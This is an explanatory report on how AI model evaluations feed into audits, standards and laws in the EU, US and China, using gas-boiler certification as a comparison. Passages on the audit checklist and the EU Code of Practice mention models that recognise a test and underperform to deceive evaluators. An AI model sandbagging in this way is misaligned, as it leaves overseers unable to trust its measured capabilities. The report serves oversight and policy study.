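# AI model evaluations in audits, standards and regulation, and what it takes to make them auditable

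## Evaluations, audits and standards, and how they came to be linked

An AI evaluation is a test or study that measures what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what it does with safeguards in place. A typical one gives the model a set of questions or tasks and counts the successes. Researchers devised such tests to compare their methods, and for years the results affected little besides rankings. Developers now also use evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to include them in the duties of "frontier" companies, those with the most capable models. A score can become evidence that a company kept a promise or obeyed a law.

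Somebody has to check evidence of that kind, and older industries have precise terms for such checks. People in AI have borrowed the terms without always keeping their meanings, and they use "audit" most loosely. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) applies it both to a company's review of its own systems and to the investigation by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In September 2026 executives of six technology companies signed a White House document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). That wording does not distinguish between two jobs that boiler factories keep separate.

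### What the words mean for a boiler

Gas boilers are a good example because EU law sets out every step. The first is a requirement that a boiler in normal use operate safely and present no danger to people, domestic animals or property, according to EUR-Lex's summary *appliances burning gaseous fuels*.

Nobody can measure the absence of danger directly, so engineers write standards. A standard is a published document, agreed through a recognised body, that sets out requirements or methods. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), use a water pipe to explain two types. A performance standard specifies the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test it, but leaves the material to the maker. A design standard prescribes copper of a certain gauge. They prefer performance standards where possible.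 They also warn that a standard covering only a coffee pot's cord, and not its heating element, isn't enough to show buyers that the pot is electrically safe.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a new boiler. Under *Regulation (EU) 2016/426 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the manufacturer applies to a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has authorised to assess products, and submits drawings, a risk analysis, test reports and specimens. The notified body measures a specimen or has a laboratory do so. This is testing, the counterpart of an AI evaluation. Testing produces a result but, as Carnahan and Phelps stress, does not include any statement that the product meets its requirements.

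The notified body also checks that the manufacturer built the specimen to the drawings. Confirming a specific claim in this way is called verification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside checks on leading developers, uses the word in the same sense. Its example is confirming a company's figure for the computing power used to train a model.

If the boiler passes, the notified body issues a certificate. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. A company that gives the assurance about its own product makes a declaration of conformity instead. The boiler needs both a certificate for the design and a declaration for the boilers that go on sale. The certificate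 lasts ten years at most and needs an addition whenever the manufacturer makes a change that might affect conformity.

A good design doesn't guarantee that the factory will build it well, so on one of the routes open to the manufacturer the notified body also audits the quality system. Under *Regulation (EU) 2016/426 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, its team visits the premises, reads inspection reports, test data, calibration data and records of staff qualifications, returns at least once every two years, and may make unannounced visits. An audit is an evidence-based check, by a party with no stake in the result, of whether stated claims or practices meet stated criteria, which are rules or thresholds. An auditor may run tests, and sometimes does on an unannounced visit to a boiler factory, but most of the work is reading records of tests that other people ran.

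Accreditation is formal recognition by an authoritative body that a laboratory or auditor is competent to do a defined kind of work. Testing laboratories are assessed against the standard ISO/IEC 17025.

Conformity assessment is the general term for these activities. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official vocabulary, defines it as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The demonstration can have a negative result, and its object can be a claim or an organisation as well as a product. This breadth suits AI, where checkers are usually given a claim to assess.

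In AI, these terms are newer and less precise. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures AI models, AI systems or the organisations that run them. They reserve "frontier AI auditing" for work in which outside parties, with deep and secure access to non-public information, verify a developer's claims and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. They use four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence such an audit can give.

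Much of what people call an AI audit falls short of this. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) took three conditions from aerospace: an independent external auditor, a systematic and traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence from tests at the same level as the requirement, so a requirement on the whole aircraft needs a test of the whole aircraft. They then reviewed 58 documents about audits of AI as part of larger systems, and found large gaps between these documents and what auditors in other fields expect. Nearly two thirds of the documents proposed an audit approach rather than applying an existing one. Their search closed in November 2024, so newer work is missing. They also cite a count by Rismani and colleagues in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system.

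### Who hands what to whom

Five parties matter, and each depends on what another one supplies.

| Party | For a boiler | For an AI model | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | EU lawmakers and national authorities | The same, plus American states | The duty, to everyone below |
| Standards body | Committees that write gas-appliance standards | ISO, IEC and their European counterparts | Methods and limits, to developers, evaluators and auditors |
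| Developer | The boiler manufacturer | The company that trains the model | The product, its documents and a claim about it, to evaluator and auditor |
| Evaluator | The testing laboratory | An in-house team or an outside group | A result and the record behind it, to developer and auditor |
| Auditor | The notified body | An outside party with access to the records | A finding with reasons, to the developer, the regulator and sometimes the public |

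In AI the rows overlap, because one company may write the criteria, run the evaluation and announce the verdict. The criteria are usually in the company's safety framework, a published document that sets out which risks it tests for, what results trigger action, and what that action is. Carnahan and Phelps note that industries generally use a supplier's own declaration where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with it. A frontier developer's statement about its own model is also a supplier's declaration, but the model's failures may be serious.

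Developers decide which outside evaluators get access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out, and researchers who probe a model risk losing that access or facing legal threats. A boiler manufacturer has less control over its testing. It chooses its notified body, but it must declare in writing that it has not applied to another one and must supply more specimens if the testers need them.

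### Audit readiness

A claim from an evaluation is audit-ready when someone who was not present can check it from the evaluation's records, against criteria fixed beforehand. Auditability is a broader property of an AI system and the organisation that built it. Verma and colleagues define it as the capacity of an AI system, including the processes behind it, to undergo systematic and independent evaluation against set standards, and they tie it to documentation, traceable data and access to logs. Audit readiness has to be established for each claim, because a well-documented model can still have a score that nobody can reconstruct.

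Neither state requires publication. Verma and colleagues separate auditability from transparency because a company can keep its test records confidential and still open them to an auditor. Companies also publish results without making them auditable. Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a report that includes evaluation results, but NPR found that details of how they reached those results can be scant.

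Evaluators, as well as developers, need to keep records that an auditor can check. The evaluator chooses the prompts, tools, number of attempts and marking scheme, and holds the transcripts. If the evaluator's notes are poor, the developer cannot supply better ones a year later. This applies to independent nonprofits as much as to in-house teams. Similarly, an auditor at a boiler factory checks calibration data, among other records, because a reading from a faulty gauge is worthless even if it was recorded honestly.

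NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological capabilities, five business days with the Astra model before public release. SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary set of minimum operating conditions for evaluators, which gives 20 business days as the time an independent evaluation often needs. Readers can therefore give the result less weight because the testing was rushed, which few people outside the two organisations would otherwise have known.

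People rarely create records like these unless they expect someone to ask for them. Michael Power, an accounting scholar quoted by Verma and colleagues, described an audit as "an active process of making things auditable".

### From research benchmark to legal duty

Machine-learning researchers relied on benchmarks, shared sets of test questions with known answers, long before anyone proposed regulating the field. A famous example is ImageNet, a yearly image-recognition contest that began in 2010. These tests did not need an auditor because a rival laboratory could usually download the test, and often the model, and repeat the evaluation. That safeguard weakened once the leading models became commercial products that outsiders could query but not download.

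One response was documentation, such as the model cards that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. These short documents state a model's intended uses and its test results for different groups of people. System cards developed from them and are longer. Also in 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission included auditability in its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI.

In July 2023 seven American companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that internal and external testers would evaluate their systems before release. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for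 severe risks, which a few had already done.

By then, people disagreed about whether to replace voluntary commitments with requirements. *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, argued that compulsory independent evaluations, where warranted, would check false claims and encourage better testing. Some commenters objected that there were hardly any standards to evaluate against and that the cost would burden smaller businesses. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". OpenAI thought voluntary commitments should suffice for testing before release. NTIA listed Anthropic among those in favour of compulsory red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour from a model.

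The cost objection is strong for a start-up but weak for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model. The objection about missing standards was better, and it still applied in September 2026, when evaluators told NPR that there were no standards for how they work with the companies they evaluate or for what goes into their reports.

Governments nevertheless introduced binding rules. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Some American states have since passed their own laws.

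### Fourteen tasks out of a hundred

A fictional developer's safety framework requires added safeguards for any model that solves 20% or more of a fixed set of network-intrusion tasks. The developer's new model solves 14 of 100, so the developer reports that the model is below the threshold.

The arithmetic is correct, but the report combines a measurement (14 solved tasks) with a verdict (below the threshold) and suggests that the model needs no added safeguards. Brundage and colleagues complain that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, whether its result generalises, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings. An auditor would want to know at least the following.

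- Which model took the test? Developers produce many versions, and the one that scored 14 may not be the one that customers get.
- Who picked the 100 tasks, and when did they fix the set? Had the model met any of the tasks in training?
- What counted as a solution, who or what did the marking, and what happened to attempts in which the test software crashed?
- How hard did the evaluators try? Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and effort that bring out a model's full ability. A model with one attempt and a short time limit will solve fewer tasks than the same model with ten attempts and good tools, and a real intruder will take the ten.
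- Did the model recognise that it was in a test, and hold back? Did it refuse some tasks that it could have solved?
- How firm is the 14? Another run, or another 100 tasks of the same kind, would give a somewhat different number. The developer needed a decision rule, fixed before the test, for turning a score and its uncertainty into a verdict. Did it have one?
- Did anyone run the test more than once, and what did the other runs show?
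- Who ran it, how many days did they have, and could the developer have stopped them from publishing a worse number?
- What has changed since? Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as developers alter the model and the software around it.
- Do the 100 tasks resemble the break-ins that the developer is worried about?
- Why 20%, and who is allowed to change it?

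Good records would settle most of these questions. The question about the 20% is harder, because an auditor who takes the framework as the criteria has to accept the figure, however generous, and can only report whether the developer stuck to it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define metrics and criteria themselves, not confined to those a company has selected. This difficulty hardly comes up for the boiler, because the manufacturer does not write the safety requirements the boiler has to meet.

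## Laws and commitments that require evaluation and audit

Several of the new laws on frontier AI leave developers to write their own criteria. The laws impose four separate duties, which are easy to confuse:

- A duty to evaluate makes the developer test its model. The clearest case is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act.
- A duty to disclose makes the developer publish, or report to officials, what it tested and what it found. California's SB 53 works this way.
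- A duty of audit makes the developer hire an independent outsider to check its conduct. Illinois's SB 315 imposes one from 2028.
- A duty to let a regulator test puts the model itself in front of officials. Article 92 of the AI Act gives the European Commission that power.

The fictional developer's model solved 14 of 100 network-intrusion tasks, below the developer's own limit of 20. A duty to evaluate would require the developer to run tests of this kind, and a duty to disclose would require it to publish the score. An auditor would check whether the developer tested the model as it had committed to in its framework. A regulator with access could rerun the tasks with better tools and get a score of 23, which is over the limit.

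### The European Union

The AI Act's heaviest duties for model developers apply only to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their failures could affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. The Commission can add other models to the group.

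Under Article 55 the developer must evaluate such a model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It must also carry out and document adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article sets no pass mark and does not require outside evaluators, since the Act's preamble treats internal and independent external testing as alternatives. An annex requires the technical file to describe the evaluation strategy, with its criteria, metrics and results. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can demand that file.

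For most of these risks, nobody had written the "standardised protocols" that Article 55 requires. The Act therefore lets developers rely on a code of practice until harmonised European standards exist. Independent experts drafted the Code, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter contains most of the detail missing from Article 55. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

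Signatories promise state-of-the-art evaluations for four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An appendix requires the tests to have internal validity (the result reflects what the test set out to measure), external validity (the result carries over to conditions outside the test) and reproducibility. It also requires testers to try about as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out the model's capabilities (elicitation), and to reduce the chance that the model deceives them by underperforming. Signatories have therefore already promised to deal with several of the questions that an auditor would ask about the 14.

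The Code also requires independent external evaluators, in addition to the in-house team, with two exceptions. A signatory doesn't need them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. A signatory that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it needs closer scrutiny because the company that did the searching also decides how much the missing evidence matters.

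The Code asks each signatory for internal assurance, and for external assurance where appropriate, but it does not require an outside audit of the signatory's whole process. The signatory sends its safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, which is responsible for judging them.

The AI Office usually starts by asking the developer for documents. If those are not enough to establish whether the developer complies, Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the Office to evaluate the model itself. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and can request access to the model through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. Each access request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline.

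Article 92 lets the Commission follow up on doubts about a model, but the EU does not require developers to submit each new model for official testing before release. The Commission has had this power since August 2026. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has used the power, because Article 92 does not require a public announcement and the Act requires officials to keep what they learn confidential. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the underlying duties, which further limits the models the Commission can target early on.

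### California, New York and Illinois

American states have gone further than the EU on audits but not as far on testing. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three state laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from Illinois's audit requirement. All three apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The main duties fall on the larger companies, which must publish and follow a safety framework, issue transparency reports, and report catastrophic-risk assessments and critical safety incidents to state officials.

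California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to explain in a framework how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they assess whether a model has reached them. Developers must then follow their own frameworks. The law lists no tests, so it requires evaluation only indirectly, and the duty is only as demanding as the framework the company writes. When a developer releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments and their results and report how far third parties took part, though it does not have to involve any.

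California came close to requiring annual third-party audits. SB 1047 included them, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. An earlier draft of SB 53 also included them, but the legislature removed them before the final vote.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it after passage to bring it close to California's law, but it has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (72 hours instead of 15 days) and an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither state requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

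Illinois will require audits of large frontier developers under SB 315. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer at more than $500 million in the preceding year.

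Law firms describe the scope of this audit differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor examines the developer's compliance with the Act's obligations and assesses its internal controls for compliance, while Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's framework requirements. The difference could matter for the transparency report, which is also among the Act's obligations. The report, which a developer may include in a system card, must summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. On Skadden's reading, an auditor would have good reason to compare the published results with the records behind them, whereas on Wilson Sonsini's, the auditor could concentrate on the framework and not examine the system card.

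On either reading, the auditor accepts the framework as written. Suppose the fictional developer commits in its framework to one attempt at each task. An auditor confirms that the company allowed one attempt, recorded 14 solutions and applied the limit of 20, so the audit finds no violation. Ten attempts might have produced 31 solutions, but the auditor had no reason to check because the company never promised ten.

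In this kind of audit, an outsider with the records could still find that the company tested an older version of the model, left out a run that went badly, or raised the limit after seeing the score. Illinois also requires developers to publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days, as Skadden notes, so a change to the limit made to fit a score would at least be on record. The Act also sets requirements for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 also address who may audit.

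### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has been considering a federal version since June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the draft would have required the largest developers to undergo third-party audits twice a year. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft was split into 11 bills so that each could go to the right committee. The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party.

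The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into tiers, and companies in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

The lowest tier covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. The report must include any catastrophic risk assessments the developer conducted under its framework, their results, and the extent of third-party involvement. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. But the bill requires a framework only from the next tier up, and it does not require developers in the lowest tier to assess anything, so they could comply by truthfully reporting that they had done no assessments.

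A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. It would have to write, publish and follow a framework that sets out its risk thresholds, how it assesses models against them, and how it uses a third party to assess both the risk of crossing a threshold and the effectiveness of its safeguards. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. This could be an important difference from the state laws, because the Under Secretary could forbid the weakest frameworks. How much it would achieve depends on regulations that do not yet exist.

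Large developers must also hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" with their own framework. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes and explains material deviations, assesses internal controls, and sets out the methods used. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The bill's wording is narrower than Skadden's account of the Illinois audit because it covers only the framework, not the Act's other obligations. An auditor under this clause would have no mandate to check the transparency report, except where the framework commits the developer to accurate reporting.

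The top tier consists of companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, again over 36 months. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies qualify. These companies must also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), an assessor licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO assesses whether the framework and the company's governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. Its assessment covers the company's internal use of models as well as public releases.

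The bill's standard for adequacy is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which it defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing materially, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An IVO would therefore have to weigh benefits such as cheaper software and faster drug research against a small and disputed probability of a mass-casualty attack, and there is no established method for doing this. Two competent IVOs could agree on every test result for the same model and still come to opposite conclusions. A company whose model has very large commercial benefits might also argue that almost any risk is worth taking.

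Even so, this tier contains the only duty in the American bills and statutes discussed so far that would let an outsider tell a developer that its 20% limit is too high. Its requirements for the tests are also more detailed. An applicant for a licence must submit its benchmarks, metrics and methods, and a plan for keeping them up to date, and the Under Secretary must find every element adequate. The IVO reports to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months. It must file a supplemental report within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", which comes close to re-running an evaluation.

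*Congress moves at tech pace* praises the bill for no longer letting a laboratory with plenty of capital but no revenue escape every duty, as the June draft did. Such a laboratory would now have to produce transparency and incident reports. But the large tier requires both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would still not need a framework or an audit. The Under Secretary couldn't fix this by regulation, because the bill only allows the thresholds to be raised.

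The system would also take time to start. Annual compliance audits would begin a year after enactment, and the duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with capacity for a client. If the bill had become law in December 2026 and officials had used their full 180 days to write the licensing rules, the first compulsory adequacy assessments would have come in mid-2028 at the earliest.

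OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the bill's audit provisions in September, the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. It also wanted Congress to clarify some of the auditing provisions and to leave state laws in place until their federal replacements were ready.

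The main dispute is over preempting state law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the July text would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The summary cites SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of such laws. Companies would gain a single set of rules, but Illinois could lose its audit requirement before anyone had carried out an audit under it.

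### Government review, and the bill after the elections

Another approach is for the government to test models itself. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking frontier developers to submit models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". Lau, Frame and Lennett report that the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified benchmarking process. Submission is voluntary, but that same month the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, and asked OpenAI to limit the release of another. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider. Companies would presumably take these interventions into account when deciding whether to submit models.

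In 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy and prohibit developers from deploying a covered model unless they took part. A later Senate draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office also has sections on an "obligation to participate" and an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program".

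The two approaches differ mainly over who can be trusted to test models and who knows enough to do it. Officials can use classified information about weapons that a private auditor may never see, and they don't depend on a developer for fees. But a government that tests models can also favour or punish companies, and the June export controls made that worry more concrete. The FRONTIER Act leaves the routine work to licensed private bodies and reserves emergency orders for the Secretary of Commerce.

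The November 2026 elections changed the House bill's prospects. Democrats won a majority of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In September, Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a vote on a combined bill in December. By the end of November, according to the same roundup, Politico was reporting that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without him. The new version would make companies disclose information about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop its own successors without much human input, and submit to audits of it.

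It would also replace the ban on state laws with a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, according to a summary Trahan released on 19 November, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text had not been published by the end of the month. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who decides whether a state law is "more protective". This could be difficult to decide for audits, because Illinois might have the stricter rule on one point, such as checking the transparency report, and the weaker one on another, such as adequacy.

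Bills that the current Congress has not passed lapse when it ends in early January 2027, so the July text is now mostly useful as a record of what members of both parties were once willing to sponsor. Any new bill from Trahan would need a new number and, unless Obernolte returns, would have a different Republican partner or none. It would still need the signature of a president who prefers voluntary commitments.

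### The White House Accord

The president's preferred voluntary commitment is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with the president but did not sign. The accord has no legal force, although it mentions the possibility of making the measures law later.

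The outside assessor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what is intended, so an alarm set at the wrong level can still operate as intended. The task does not require the assessor to test what the model can do. The assessor's reports go to the board committee.

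On 3 December the White House announced dates, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports:

- By 31 December 2026 the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027 they committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls.
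- Also by 31 January, each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors would presumably use as criteria, and the first board reviews are due on the same day as the standards. This order is odd. A generous explanation is that auditors who arrive early can help shape sensible criteria, though auditors in older industries try to avoid checking work they helped to design. January's reviews can cover little more than whether the companies have set up the system. Outsiders can easily check whether each of the six companies has named an auditor by New Year.

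### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research or internal use. Under Article 17, a provider whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Under Article 19, regulators can inspect a service, and the provider must explain its training data and algorithms and give technical support.

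TC260-003, a technical document published in February 2024 by the national committee for cybersecurity standards, sets out the test that the Measures lack. This test is far more specific than anything in the European or American texts. The provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services. The provider then draws at least 1,000 of these questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.

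The test also covers refusals. The provider needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and samples at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Without the 5% limit, a model could pass this part by refusing everything. The provider may do the assessment itself or commission a third party.

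A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over this role in November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, not compulsory, but a company that needs the authorities to accept its filing has good reason to follow it. The Chinese rules are instructive on auditability because a public body has fixed the sample size and the pass mark, which the fictional developer's 20% lacks. However, the provider writes the questions and can write easy ones within each category. The rules also mainly cover what the model tells the public, so a model could pass comfortably and still be very good at breaking into networks.

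### Who must do what

| Rule | What it asks, and of whom | Does it bind? | Does it check the evaluation, or only the developer's own framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them and document adversarial testing | Yes | The evaluation, which must reflect the state of the art; no pass mark |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Signatories must run rigorous tests and usually bring in outside evaluators | Voluntary, but others must show another adequate way to comply | Both; the AI Office reviews the framework and the model report |
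| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Developers must give the Commission access to the model on request | Yes, since August 2026 | The model itself, through the Commission's own tests |
| California, SB 53 | Large developers must publish and follow a framework and disclose their assessments | Yes, since January 2026 | The framework only; no audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Yes, from January 2027 | The framework only; no audit |
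| Illinois, SB 315 | The same, plus an annual independent audit | Yes, from January 2027; audits from January 2028 | The framework and internal controls, and on Skadden's reading the Act's other duties |
| FRONTIER Act, lowest tier | Frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents | No, a bill | Neither |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | They must follow a framework and undergo an annual audit | No, a bill | The framework, subject to federal minimum requirements |
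| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | They must also retain a licensed IVO | No, a bill | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate; officials may order a check of the findings |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Developers may submit models for government review before release | No | The model itself, through classified government benchmarks |
| White House Accord | Six companies promise internal controls and an outside auditor or evaluator | No | Whether the company's own controls work as intended |
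| China, Interim Measures and GB/T 45654-2025 | Providers of public services that can influence opinion must assess them and file their algorithms | The Measures bind; the standard is formally a recommendation | The model's answers, against fixed pass marks |

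## How standards bodies turn test methods into requirements

Some of these rules depend on standards that lawmakers did not write. Article 55 of the AI Act refers to "standardised protocols", and California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards. China's standards committee has already written a test with a pass mark, while European and American committees are still working on theirs.

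### From a textbook rule to a contract

Machine-learning students learn early not to test a model on the material they used to tune it. *AI Evaluation Authorities* (Chadda, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) quotes the advice on test sets from Russell and Norvig's standard textbook: "lock it away until you are completely done with learning". Evaluators can break this rule too. If they adjust their prompts until the model solves more of 100 tasks, and then report its score on those same tasks, the score partly reflects how well the prompts suit them.

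Guidance documents usually come next. Government AI institutes from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to split their tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the reported score.

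The fictional developer with 100 tasks might split them into sets of 3, 75 and 22. The official score would then come from only 22 tasks. Solving four would score 18% and solving five would score 23%, so one more solved task would put the model over the 20% limit. The developer would need many more tasks, though NAAIMES says its percentages are only a rule of thumb.

Guidance can leave the details of a test method to the evaluator's judgement, but a consensus standard often can't. ISO and IEC use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation, and an auditor can report nonconformity only against a "shall". A committee that wants to write "evaluators shall keep a separate test set" has to decide how big the set must be, who holds it, and what evidence would show that nobody looked at it. National delegations comment and vote on successive drafts, which commonly takes about three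 years.

NIST is trying to shorten this stage with "zero drafts", first versions that it writes with public input and then offers to a standards body. It has outlined one on testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which would help organisations derive requirements from their objectives and work out which requirements they can test in practice.

A finished standard doesn't bind anyone by itself. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) points out that ISO standards are not law, but regulators adopt or adapt them and companies write them into contracts. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk guidance for generative AI.

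A buyer can make a test method binding by writing it into a contract, without waiting for a standards body to reach consensus. NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to support AI evaluation during procurement. If a purchasing office made NIST's voluntary advice a condition of sale, a supplier that ignored it by tuning its prompts on the test set would breach its contract.

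### What a harmonised European standard does

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has formally requested. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, products that comply with it benefit from a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A boiler maker may choose not to follow the harmonised gas-appliance standards, but then it has to show some other way that its boiler is safe.

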